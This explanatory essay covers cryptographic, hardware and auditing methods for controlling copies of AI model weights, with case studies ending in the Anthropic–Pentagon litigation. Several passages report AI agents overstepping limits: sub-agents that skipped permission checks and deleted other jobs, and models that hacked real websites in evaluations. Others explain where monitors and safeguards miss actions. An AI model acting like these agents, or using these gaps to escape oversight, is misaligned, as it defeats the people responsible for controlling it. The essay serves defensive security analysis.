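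A government and a developer have tried sharing control through an enclave. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic provided a model and the UK's AI Safety Institute provided biology questions it wanted to keep secret. OpenMined, a privacy technology organization, put both in an enclave. Neither side could read what the other had contributed, and the evaluation took less than two hours. The trial is good evidence that a company and a public body can agree on rules for sharing control and enforce them. But the rules covered only one evaluation and did not stop Anthropic from running its own copy of the model elsewhere.

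### Computing with weights that nobody can read

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls an arrangement "shared model governance" if a model can be trained or run only when every party agrees. For every use to require that agreement, the parties have to run the model without ever rebuilding the key or the weights. Secure multiparty computation lets them do this by calculating directly with shares.

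Suppose two parties hold a weight of 7 as the shares 3 and 4, with all arithmetic done modulo 11. To double the weight, each party doubles its own share. The results, 6 and 8, add up to 14, which is twice 7 and equals 3 modulo 11. The parties do not have to communicate to do this, and neither learns the weight.

Multiplying two hidden numbers, such as a weight of 7 and a user's input of 2, takes more work:

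1. Before the calculation, the parties receive shares of two random numbers and of their product. Say the random numbers are 4 and 9. Their product is 36, or 3 modulo 11.
2. The parties reveal how far each hidden number is from its random partner. The differences are 7 − 4 = 3 and 2 − 9 = −7, or 4. They give nothing away, because nobody knows the random numbers.
3. The answer is 3 + (3 × 9) + (4 × 4) + (3 × 4) = 58, which is 3 modulo 11, the same as 7 × 2. Each party can calculate its own share of this sum without seeing the other's.
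4. The parties throw the random numbers away, because using them twice would reveal how hidden values are related.

In the vaccine example, the government body could now agree in January and refuse in March, and the refusal would work. Without the body's participation, the developer would have only shares that look like random numbers.

The drawback is that this kind of calculation is slow. A model performs billions of multiplications for each token, which is a word or part of one. It also has to compare numbers, for instance to check whether one is negative, and this is difficult when nobody can see them. *Federated Inference* (2026) tested small models on a laptop and found that calculating this way made them about 50 to 200 times slower, not counting any time spent on a network.

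Larger models are slower still. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for hosted models, a system called PUMA was the first to be evaluated on a model with 7 billion weights. It divided the work among three parties and needed about five minutes per token, so a 500-token answer would take about 42 hours. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) puts BumbleBee, a two-party system, at about eight minutes per token on ordinary processors. The same paper cites slowdowns of less than 7 percent for enclaves.

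*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) was much faster. On two servers, each with a recent graphics chip, a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion weights took 10.6 seconds to process 64 tokens. A single chip would normally complete this pass in a small fraction of a second. The pass also used up 160 gigabytes of random data, which the servers cannot reuse.

Distance between the parties would add to the time. Ma and colleagues measured 1.1 seconds for BERT-base, a much smaller language model, and estimated that a connection with a four-millisecond delay would raise this to 9.9 seconds. Their design treats the weights as public by default and hides only the user's input, and hiding the weights too would make it slower. It is therefore more useful as a guide to running time than as a working system for custody.

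If the time and random material needed grew in proportion to the number of weights, a trillion-weight model would take about 22 minutes to process the same 64 tokens and use up 20 terabytes of random material. That could be acceptable for a model that people consult a few times a year, but no company could serve customers this way. A company would want an ordinary copy for its normal business, and it could run that copy without the custodians' consent.

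Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, has similar problems. In principle, decrypting a model's answer could require a key from every party. But THOR, a homomorphic encryption system, took around ten minutes on a graphics chip to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, according to *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*.

These methods also assume that the parties do not pool their shares. Ma and colleagues assume that their two servers never collude and that both follow the rules, though one may try to learn what it can from the messages it receives. In a custody arrangement built this way, two colluding parties could rebuild the weights as soon as one sent the other its share, and an inventory would not reveal that they had done so.

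A developer that trains a model in the ordinary way has all the weights before they are divided. Multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption could avoid this, but *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018), a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, points out that both were too slow to train large networks.

### Spreading the layers across parties

The DeepMind paper proposes dividing the model itself. A language model is a stack of layers, each with its own weights. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer below, computes a result and passes it up. If the developer held the bottom third of the layers, a government body the middle third and a trustee the top third, all three would have to take part every time the model ran. Each would run its layers at full speed on unencrypted weights.

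Dividing a model's layers among several parties is far less expensive to run than multiparty computation, but it offers weaker protection because each party can read and copy its own layers. Someone with two thirds of the model might be able to train a replacement for the rest, so the method's security depends on how much that training would cost.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to models that many strangers train together over the internet. Contributors are meant to earn money from the finished model, which would be impossible if one of them could take it and run it privately. No contributor holds every layer at once, but one could eventually collect them all by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names to receive different layers.

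Their defense is to keep changing the weights without changing what the model does. Suppose one party's last step multiplies a number by 6 and the next party's first step multiplies it by 5, so together they multiply it by 30. If the first party doubles its 6 to 12 and the second halves its 5 to 2.5, the result is still 30. But someone who copied the 6 before the change and the 2.5 after it would get 15. The real system uses large random matrices instead of the number 2, and the parties discard each matrix after applying it. This protects layers much as renewal protects Shamir's shares, because pieces copied at different times do not work together.

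The overhead is small. In tests by Long and colleagues, models with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights predicted text just as well after 10,000 changes. Making a change every 30 seconds added about 3 percent to the response time and 10 percent to the memory required. The method added 1.6 percent to the training time for several sizes of the older model GPT-2. But they simulated these tests on single machines, so the delays on a real network could be quite different.

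Long and colleagues also tried to put mismatched layers back together. The combined model at first performed about as badly as an untrained one, and retraining it to a modest standard took at least 60 percent of the computing needed to train from scratch. Another attack needs less computing but works only if the thief sees the same text pass through the model before and after a change. The thief can then use simple algebra to find the missing matrix. Long and colleagues consider this attack impractical and easy to prevent. It may be harder to prevent in a custody arrangement, where the people under suspicion could be choosing the text.

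The method has an advantage for custody because it works during training. If several parties trained a model this way from the start, no one would ever have a complete plaintext checkpoint to hide.

However, the protection depends on having many participants. For a model divided into S stages, with R machines running each stage, Long and colleagues calculate that a thief must capture all the stages within three consecutive changes. If the thief controls a fraction p of the machines and the system assigns them at random, the chance of capturing any given stage in that time is 1 − (1 − p)^(3R), and the chance of capturing all of them is (1 − (1 − p)^(3R))^S.

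If there are ten stages with three machines each, a thief with 1 percent of the machines has an 8.6 percent chance of capturing a given stage and about a 2 in 100 billion chance of capturing all ten. A change every 30 seconds gives the thief about a million attempts a year, so the yearly risk is roughly 1 in 40,000. With 10 percent of the machines, the chances rise to 61 percent for a given stage and 0.7 percent for all ten, so the thief would typically succeed in about an hour.

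A custody arrangement might have only three parties, each with a third of the model. If all three colluded, they could copy their layers between one change and the next and have a complete set that fits together. If two colluded, they would have two-thirds of the model and could try to train the rest.

The cost of retraining also does little to stop a leading developer, the party that custody is most likely meant to restrain. A leading developer can afford 60 percent of a large training run, though a group of volunteers probably cannot. It also has the code, data and chips to secretly train another model from scratch.

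Long and colleagues also acknowledge that outsiders cannot inspect or disable a model whose weights are never in one place. They worry that people could use their method to host harmful AI without fear of a takedown. A public custodian would have a milder version of this problem, because the arrangement that keeps the developer from running the model alone would also make the model harder for safety researchers to examine.

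### Software that its user cannot copy

Custody would be much simpler if the weights could not be copied, but ordinary software can always be copied. In *One-Time Programs* (2008), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum set out to create programs that run only once, and they note that software alone cannot achieve this because the user can save a copy before the first run. If the program then deletes itself or records that it has been used, the user can restore the saved copy and run it again.

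They therefore add a very simple piece of hardware, a memory device that holds two keys. The user asks for one, the device supplies it, and the other is lost for good. The program's author scrambles the program so that running it takes one key for each binary digit of the input, with a different key for a 0 than for a 1. Each digit has its own device. Once the user has collected the keys for one input, any other input requires at least one key that is gone. Copying the scrambled program does not help, because the copy needs the same keys.

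The paper also describes programs that run a fixed number of times. A custodian could use one to let a developer ask a model at most 1,000 questions, so that agreeing to the first use would not mean agreeing to every later one.

The hardware needs one tamper-proof bit that records whether the device has been used, and it must never leak a key that nobody has requested. Goldwasser and colleagues considered using a fully shielded processor, but thought it too complicated to trust, because a single leaked key would break the scheme. The recent attacks on enclaves suggest that their concern was justified.

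A post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, also called *One-Time Programs* (2022), says that even the simple devices the theory requires do not exist, and describes an attempt to make do with hardware already in phones and cloud services. Size is another obstacle for AI. The program's author has to scramble the entire calculation again for every run. At an optimistic kilobyte of scrambled data per multiplication, one token from a model that uses a trillion weights would take a petabyte, or 500 times the size of the model.

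Quantum physics offers an alternative to trusted hardware. Unlike an ordinary file, an unknown quantum state generally cannot be copied, because measuring the state disturbs it. In *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money*, Aaronson (2011) asks whether a software company could sell a program as a quantum state that lets the buyer run the program but not make a second working copy.

His main result is a proof that copy protection is possible for any program that a user cannot learn from its inputs and outputs, provided that everyone has access to a quantum oracle, an imaginary black box that performs certain operations on request. Nobody knows how to build this oracle. Even with it, the proof rules out only pirates who more than double the number of working copies. The protection would also fail against someone with unlimited computing power, who could search through all possible states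 until one worked.

Without the oracle, Aaronson could offer explicit schemes only for programs that check whether a password is correct, and he could not base their security on any standard assumption. *Quantum Money from Hidden Subspaces* (2012) calls password checking "an extremely restricted functionality". *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (2020) describes a later proof that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no method can protect every program, because some cannot be protected even though nobody can learn them from their outputs. The proof does not show that a language model is one of these programs.

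Aaronson points out that copy protection is trivially impossible for software that a user can learn by watching what it does. This may be a problem for language models, because distillation does roughly that. Distillation usually produces an imperfect imitation, so the proof doesn't rule out copy protection for language models, but copy protection becomes less useful as distillation improves.

The practical difficulties are at least as large. Running a protected model would require a quantum computer, and the quantum state would have to last as long as anyone wanted to use the model. When Aaronson wrote the paper, laboratories could preserve such states for a few minutes at most. Going from a password checker to a model with a trillion weights would also be an enormous step.

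Even a perfect scheme would restrain only people who receive a protected copy. Whoever makes that copy starts with the unprotected weights, and the custodians would still have to trust the developer to delete them.

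## Logs, inventories and proofs of deletion

Custodians would not have to take the developer's word that it had deleted the weights if someone could check how many copies exist. Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts of plutonium and uranium. Computer scientists have invented logs that nobody can secretly rewrite and a test of whether a device has wiped its memory. These methods work only for the places and events that somebody has thought to include.

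### Counting plutonium and counting files

At the end of each accounting period, a nuclear plant measures all its material and compares the total with its books. The International Atomic Energy Agency calls the difference material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

The part in brackets is the book balance, and the closing stock is the physical count. Suppose a plant opens the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 120 and ships 100. Its book balance is 520 kilograms. If the staff measure 517, the MUF is 3 kilograms.

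That gap can arise without theft, because some plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes and every instrument has an error. If the standard error of the whole balance is 1 kilogram, a plant with no theft would show a shortfall of at least 3 kilograms about once in 740 periods, so an inspector should be suspicious of one that large. If the standard error is 5 kilograms, the same gap is unremarkable. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so a plant that handles tonnes of it could lose a bomb's worth without an alarming MUF. In *Plutonium: The First 50 Years* (1996), the US Department of Energy put the gap in its plutonium accounts at 2.8 tonnes. Poor measurement in the early plants probably explains most of that, but the accounts alone are not enough to rule out theft.

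Because matter is conserved, an inspector can detect a theft this way without knowing where the plutonium went.

The formula can miss an unrecorded copy of a model's weights. Suppose a developer starts the month with 12 recorded copies, makes 3 and deletes 2, so its books show 13. An engineer then makes another copy and does not record it. The inspector visits the 13 places on the list, finds 13 copies and calculates a MUF of zero. If she found the extra copy, her count would be 14 and the MUF would be −1, a surplus. She can find such a copy only by searching places that are not in the books.

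However, a hidden two-terabyte file leaves two terabytes less room on its disk for anything else, so an inspector could list every disk at a site and ask what is on each one. This might work in a closed building whose owner must declare all the equipment it buys. But encrypted data looks random, so a hidden model could pass for an encrypted backup of customer records unless the developer had to decrypt it on request. The inspector would also learn nothing about a drive that had already left the site.

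### Logs that nobody can secretly rewrite

An audit log records who did what to a system so that others can check it. It could list every copy made of the weights, but an administrator who makes a hidden copy may also be able to delete the entry that records it. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) showed how to guard against such tampering by chaining records together. The software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint, so the latest fingerprint depends on every earlier entry.

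A toy version shows the effect. Each entry is a number, and the chain of fingerprints starts from 0. Each new fingerprint is the remainder after multiplying the last one by 7, adding the new entry and dividing by 101.

| Entries in the log | Fingerprint after each entry |
|---|---|
| 12, 30, 45 (the true log) | 12, 13, 35 |
| 12, 31, 45 (second entry altered) | 12, 14, 42 |
| 12, 45 (second entry removed) | 12, 28 |

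Anyone who wrote down the final 35 can tell that the other two logs are false. With a formula this simple, a cheat could easily find different entries that also give a final 35. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which produces results 256 binary digits long, and nobody has published a practical way to find two inputs with the same result.

The log's owner could still alter an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint. To prevent this, the owner has to give the latest fingerprint regularly to witnesses it does not control. Surety, a company that Haber and Stornetta founded, began printing its fingerprints in the classified pages of the New York Times in 1995, so anyone rewriting its records would also have had to replace old newspapers in libraries. An owner might also show different versions of the log to different witnesses, so the witnesses need to compare the fingerprints they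 receive.

Checking a long chain means working through every entry. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes this much faster:

1. The software takes a fingerprint of each entry.
2. It joins the fingerprints in pairs and takes a fingerprint of each pair.
3. It repeats this until only one fingerprint is left, called the root, and sends the root to the witnesses.
4. To prove that an entry is in the log, the owner supplies the neighboring fingerprint at each level. The checker recalculates the path up to the root and compares.

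For a log of about a million entries, the proof takes 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes, because 1 doubled 20 times is about a million. A similar short proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged. A regulator could therefore check a developer's log for tampering without reading the confidential entries.

But none of this shows that the log records every event. If the engineer's copying never produced an entry, the log is incomplete even though all the fingerprints are correct. A developer can program its machines to write an entry every minute, so that an inspector would notice a gap if somebody switched the logging off. However, if the engineer copies the weights by a route that the logging never covered, the entries continue without a gap.

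Web browsers get around this problem for the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates that do not come with a signed promise of inclusion from public logs. An issuer can still create a certificate secretly, but it is nearly useless without that promise.

A custodian could apply the same idea to encrypted weights. Before releasing the decryption key, the key-holder would check that the request had appeared in a public log, as well as checking the machine's attestation. Nobody could then get the key from the key-holder without leaving a record. But the method only works if the weights can't be used without a log entry, and anyone with a plaintext copy can run it without one.

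### The stolen Microsoft key

In the years before 2023, someone stole a small but very valuable file from Microsoft. It was a signing key, a secret number that Microsoft's servers used to sign the digital passes that let people into their email. In May and June 2023, hackers used a copy of the key, which dated from 2016, to forge passes, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major security failures. Microsoft calls the hackers Storm-0558, and several sources link them to China. The hackers got into mailboxes at 22 organizations, including that of the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

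The State Department detected the intrusion, which Microsoft had missed, because the department's security staff had written their own alert for a log of who had opened which mailbox. Microsoft provided that log only to customers who paid for a premium license. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI (2023) wrote that they knew of no other log or event that would have revealed the intrusion.

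The company then drew up 46 hypotheses about how the key had left Microsoft, from an insider who took the key when Microsoft created it to an adversary with a quantum computer. In September 2023 it said that the key had probably ended up in a crash dump, a snapshot of memory that a computer saves when it fails, and that the hackers had probably reached the dump through an engineer's account in 2021. Microsoft admitted that it had no logs of the theft because of its retention policies, as TechTarget's *How Storm-0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft* reported.

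Even that answer was unsupported and may have been wrong. Microsoft soon realized that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct its public statement until March 2024. By then the Cyber Safety Review Board had concluded that the company did not know how or when the hackers got the key. The board also could not establish whether the hackers had taken other keys.

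Stolen weights would be harder to detect than this key was. To use the key, the hackers had to present forged passes to Microsoft's own servers, which let the State Department catch them. The stolen copy became useless when Microsoft stopped accepting the key in late June. Someone with plaintext weights can run them on a private machine that never contacts the developer, so there may be no suspicious visit to log and nothing to revoke.

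### Copying by people with access

Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a systems administrator for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large collection of secret NSA documents in 2013. The government has never settled how many he took. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, put the number at up to 200,000. Other officials later cited 1.7 million, and in 2016 the House intelligence committee put it at about 1.5 million. Snowden has disputed the larger totals. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said in 2014 that Snowden seemed to have taken less than investigators first thought.

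The highest of these figures is more than eight times the lowest, although they all come from a government with strong reasons and unusual powers to find out. The larger ones probably include documents that he opened or searched but may not have taken. Officials told the New York Times in December 2013 that they might never know the full extent of what he took. One reason was that his site in Hawaii lacked up-to-date monitoring software that the agency had installed elsewhere.

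Google had better records in the case of Linwei Ding, an engineer who worked on software for its AI data centers. According to the US indictment, Ding began in May 2022 to paste text from Google's confidential files into the Notes app on his company laptop. He then converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He uploaded more than 500 files this way over about a year, and Google did not notice.

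In December 2023 Google detected further uploads that Ding had made from China. He told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work. He signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and deleted any confidential material, but he did not mention the files he had uploaded earlier. Later that month Google learned that he had presented himself at a conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a startup. It then searched his past network activity and found the earlier year of uploads. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

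Google's records, unlike Microsoft's, were good enough to reconstruct the copying, but they did not prevent it, because nobody examined them closely until there was another reason to suspect the person responsible. A custodian of weights would need to keep logs for years and have someone read them. Microsoft's standard retention period for some of the relevant logs was 30 days, and the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the intrusion may have begun before the earliest date the logs covered.

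### Two failures at Anthropic

Anthropic's second risk report, published in August 2026, describes two failures in the company's record-keeping. Both show how an AI developer's logs can miss things, though neither involved the theft of weights.

Anthropic runs filters meant to block answers that would help someone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with its models and rate the answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the cause was a setting intended only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the record of what the filters flagged. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

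Anthropic had kept the raw transcripts, so it could have one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, review what the contractors had written. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from people it had asked to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that there were now more likely to be other gaps of this kind that it didn't know about.

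During those eleven months, an auditor who checked the record of flagged answers from these platforms would have found it empty and might well have been reassured. Chaining the entries and sending the fingerprints to witnesses would have made no difference, since nobody had tampered with the log.

The other failure involved an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and Anthropic's monitoring did not cover those either. One of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic believes this agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without a record.

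Anthropic found out because the jobs disappeared. If the agent had copied a file instead, every job would have kept running, with no damage to investigate.

Where Anthropic did monitor, it often looked at only a sample. One monitor read 25 percent of the potentially impactful actions from its most common coding tools, but only 0.2 percent of some other internal traffic. At the 0.2 percent rate, if copying a model took ten steps and the monitor sampled each one independently, it would read at least one of them about 2 percent of the time. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models all happened in the traffic it sampled at 0.2 percent.

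Anthropic was also slow to discover some of its models' behavior during security tests. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. In a follow-up letter to the company, the Office of U.S. Rep. Casar complains that the earliest incident went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

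Anthropic has since closed some of these gaps. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August, reports that the company has extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents. A longer-term goal, which Anthropic calls "eyes on everything", is, as thezvi quotes it, to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, including concerning behavior by human insiders. This would make it much harder for an engineer to hide a copy of the weights.

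Logging would do less against a chief executive, because the people who read the logs work for him. Outside witnesses would help somewhat. If a regulator received a fingerprint of the log every hour, the chief executive could not have an entry removed the next day without the regulator finding out. He would have to arrange beforehand for the copying to go unlogged, and he would need help from the people who run the logging.

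Bait files are another way to catch someone without recording everything. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy page (2026) still lists non-binding plans from October 2024 that include planting fake model weights on the company's systems. Nobody has an honest reason to open them, so almost any access is worth investigating. Bait works best against intruders who don't know their way around, because insiders who know where the real weights are, or who planted the fakes, will not touch it.

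### Proving that a device has wiped its memory

If the custodians know where a copy is, they may want proof that its holder has deleted it. Ordinary deletion is hard to prove because a computer that has kept a file can simply report that the file is gone. Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, get around this by making the device fill its memory with something else:

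1. A verifier who knows exactly how much memory the device has sends it that much random data.
2. The device has to overwrite everything it holds to make room, because random data cannot be compressed.
3. The device calculates a short fingerprint of all the data, using the last part it received as a key, so it can't finish the calculation early and throw the data away.
4. The verifier calculates the same fingerprint and compares.

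If a device with room for ten digits secretly keeps two digits of an old file, it can store only eight of the ten digits the verifier sends. It has a 1 in 100 chance of guessing the other two correctly. Each further digit it keeps makes success ten times less likely, so a device that tried to keep even a tiny part of a model would almost certainly guess wrong.

The proof assumes that the device gets no outside help. If it can forward the random data to a neighboring device and get the answer back, it can keep its old contents. Perito and Tsudik designed the method for small devices such as sensors, which a verifier can isolate fairly easily. In a data center, someone would have to disconnect each server from the others during the test.

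At 100 gigabits a second, a verifier could fill a server's 30 terabytes of storage in 40 minutes, and could test many servers at once. It would be harder to know how much storage the server has. Solid-state drives have more than their stated capacity, commonly 7 percent more, because they need spare cells to replace worn ones. On this server the extra would be 2.1 terabytes, enough to hide a two-terabyte model from the test if the developer could alter the drives' built-in software.

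Even a perfect proof of deletion covers only the device tested. If an engineer copied the weights to a portable drive an hour earlier, the proof that the server erased everything would still be valid, but the drive would still hold a copy.

If the weights are encrypted, the custodians could erase the key instead of the weights. Unlike other kinds of deletion, this would make every encrypted copy useless at once, including copies that nobody knows about. But the key is even easier to copy than the weights, so a copy of it may survive. The erasure would be more convincing if a sealed device had created the key and never released it, but people would then have to trust the device.

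Quantum physics could in principle provide better proof of deletion. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2020) describes a message encrypted as a quantum state. The recipient can destroy the message by measuring the state in a certain way, and the results prove that the recipient can no longer read it, even after getting the key. But anyone who runs a model must first decrypt its weights into ordinary numbers, which can be copied.

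### Orders to delete a model

Regulators already order companies to delete AI models, and they mostly rely on the companies' word. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, of misleading its users about face recognition. The FTC's 2021 order gave the company 90 days to delete the models it had built with users' photos and to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC has since imposed similar requirements on WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

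A sworn statement of deletion provides some assurance, because the person who signs it risks prosecution for lying and a cautious lawyer may insist on a proper search first. FTC orders usually also let the agency demand documents and interview employees. But an honest executive can swear only that staff deleted the copies they knew about. A statement that every copy is gone could be false without anyone having lied if an engineer had kept a checkpoint on an old drive.

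Some people who certify deletion lie or are careless. Ding signed his deletion statement while he still had hundreds of Google's files. In 2015 Facebook asked the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete data on Facebook users and accepted a certification that it had done so. In 2018 journalists reported that copies still existed. Google and Facebook each learned the truth only when outside information prompted them to look again.

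Everalbum also had little reason to keep its models once the FTC was watching, because it could hardly use them in a public app without someone noticing. A developer could benefit from a leading model in private, so it would have a strong reason to keep a copy secretly. The custodians would be relying on an oath that the model had been deleted, sworn by the people they were trying to restrain.

### The smallpox in the cold room

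An inventory can also be wrong for decades without anyone trying to deceive. After smallpox was eradicated, countries agreed to destroy their samples of the virus or hand them over. Since the 1980s, only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have had international approval to keep it.

In July 2014 staff clearing out a storage room found six more vials at a Food and Drug Administration laboratory on the National Institutes of Health campus in Bethesda, Maryland. The vials dated from the 1950s and lay among more than 300 others in old cardboard boxes. Government scientists grew live virus from two of the six. People had forgotten about the vials, and nobody seems to have hidden them. The inventory relied on each institution to know what it had.

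Model weights are more like smallpox than plutonium, because a laboratory with one live sample of the virus can grow any amount of it. One forgotten vial therefore matters as much as a whole freezer, and an inventory that is 99 percent complete may not be good enough. Weights are also easier to lose track of than vials, because training software saves checkpoints automatically and engineers move between projects.

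A search that finds nothing should still lower an inspector's estimate of the chance that a developer has an unrecorded copy. Suppose she puts that chance at 20 percent, and her search would find such a copy 70 percent of the time. If she finds nothing, the chance falls to (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8), or about 7 percent. But a 70 percent detection rate is more realistic for a forgotten copy than for a hidden one, so she learns least about the developers she has most reason to suspect. If a developer chose the hiding place knowing how she searches, she might find the copy only 20 percent of the time, and finding nothing would lower the chance only to about 17 percent.

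### Marking the copies

A forensic watermark is a hidden mark in the weights that identifies a particular copy. It can help investigators trace a copy once they have found one, but it cannot prevent copying or reveal that copying has happened.

In one simple method, the developer moves many of the weights up or down by a tiny amount, following a secret pattern. Suppose it picks a million weights that typically lie within about 0.02 of zero and moves each by 0.0001. To test a file, it reverses the sign of every weight that the pattern moved down, then averages all million. In an unmarked model the values nearly cancel out, and the average typically lies within 0.00002 of zero. In the marked copy the average is around 0.0001, which an unmarked model would reach by chance less than once in a million tests. The changes are too small to affect the model's answers much.

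In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compared watermarks with two other defenses: making the weights harder to compress and making them a moving target for a thief. They found watermarks the most promising because they are cheap and reasonably robust.

Watermarks would be especially useful if several institutions each held a full copy. If each copy has its own pattern, a careless holder can expect to take the blame for a leak. But two holders who colluded to leak a copy could find the marks by looking for differences between their files.

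The investigators also need the weights to run this test. If a thief runs the model privately, or lets customers see only its answers, the investigators have no file to examine. A mark identifies the copy that leaked but doesn't show how many further copies people have made from it.

A mark also doesn't help with copies made before the developer added it. Anthropic had a similar problem with some transcripts that it wanted to keep out of its training data. thezvi reports that the company found it had trained on many of them anyway, partly because people had copied the files before anyone added the marker strings that its filters looked for. Likewise, a developer that marks its weights at the end of training leaves its earlier checkpoints unmarked, and whoever adds the marks always has the unmarked file.

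## When a government runs its own copy: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Some copies leave a developer's systems with its permission. American intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon runs them on systems that Anthropic cannot enter. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over what the military may do with the models. The lawsuits that followed documented that Anthropic had almost no power over the copy it had already handed over, but rather more over the next version.

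### How the Pentagon got its copies

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the arrangement. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic gives the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors and does not help operate it. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model themselves before it goes into use.

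On its commercial service, Anthropic limits misuse by training Claude to refuse some requests, running safeguards that detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and requiring customers to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov's only such safeguard is a program that scores prompts for risk but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those limits and could not directly see how the military used the model.

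Most of these technical facts come from declarations by Anthropic's staff, who were answering an accusation that the company had too much power over the model. The declarations are probably reliable, because the government had a strong reason to contest them and did not. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also acknowledged that it knew less about how outsiders used its models than about how its own staff used them, and it expected those outsiders to include major governments.

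The partners who host the models may be able to switch them off, but they have government contracts of their own to protect.

### The dispute over two limits

In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not address the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it disagreed.

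The Pentagon objected to the principle of a vendor veto. Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over it. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the military, and refused only to supply Claude for a few uses he considered unsafe or undemocratic.

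Hegseth gave the company three days. If it still refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might tamper with government systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. The California court later observed that the two threats together implied Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

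Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and similar departments six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic and written the memo calling it a threat, emailed Amodei that he thought they were close to a deal.

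The Pentagon had made two designations under two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts.

| | Section 3252 designation | Section 4713 designation |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions to it or otherwise subvert it | The same kinds of sabotage, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
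| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

The California court found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them in public, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had no concrete basis for believing it would sabotage its models. The court also ruled against Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic, which the government conceded the statute did not authorize. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

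The judges in Washington had already refused in April to suspend the other designation while they considered it. They were reluctant to manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Their September ruling was consistent with the California one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority did not dispute the California court's reading of the narrower law, but considered the 2018 law behind Section 4713 to be broader. The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its own supply chain, while other agencies can still use it.

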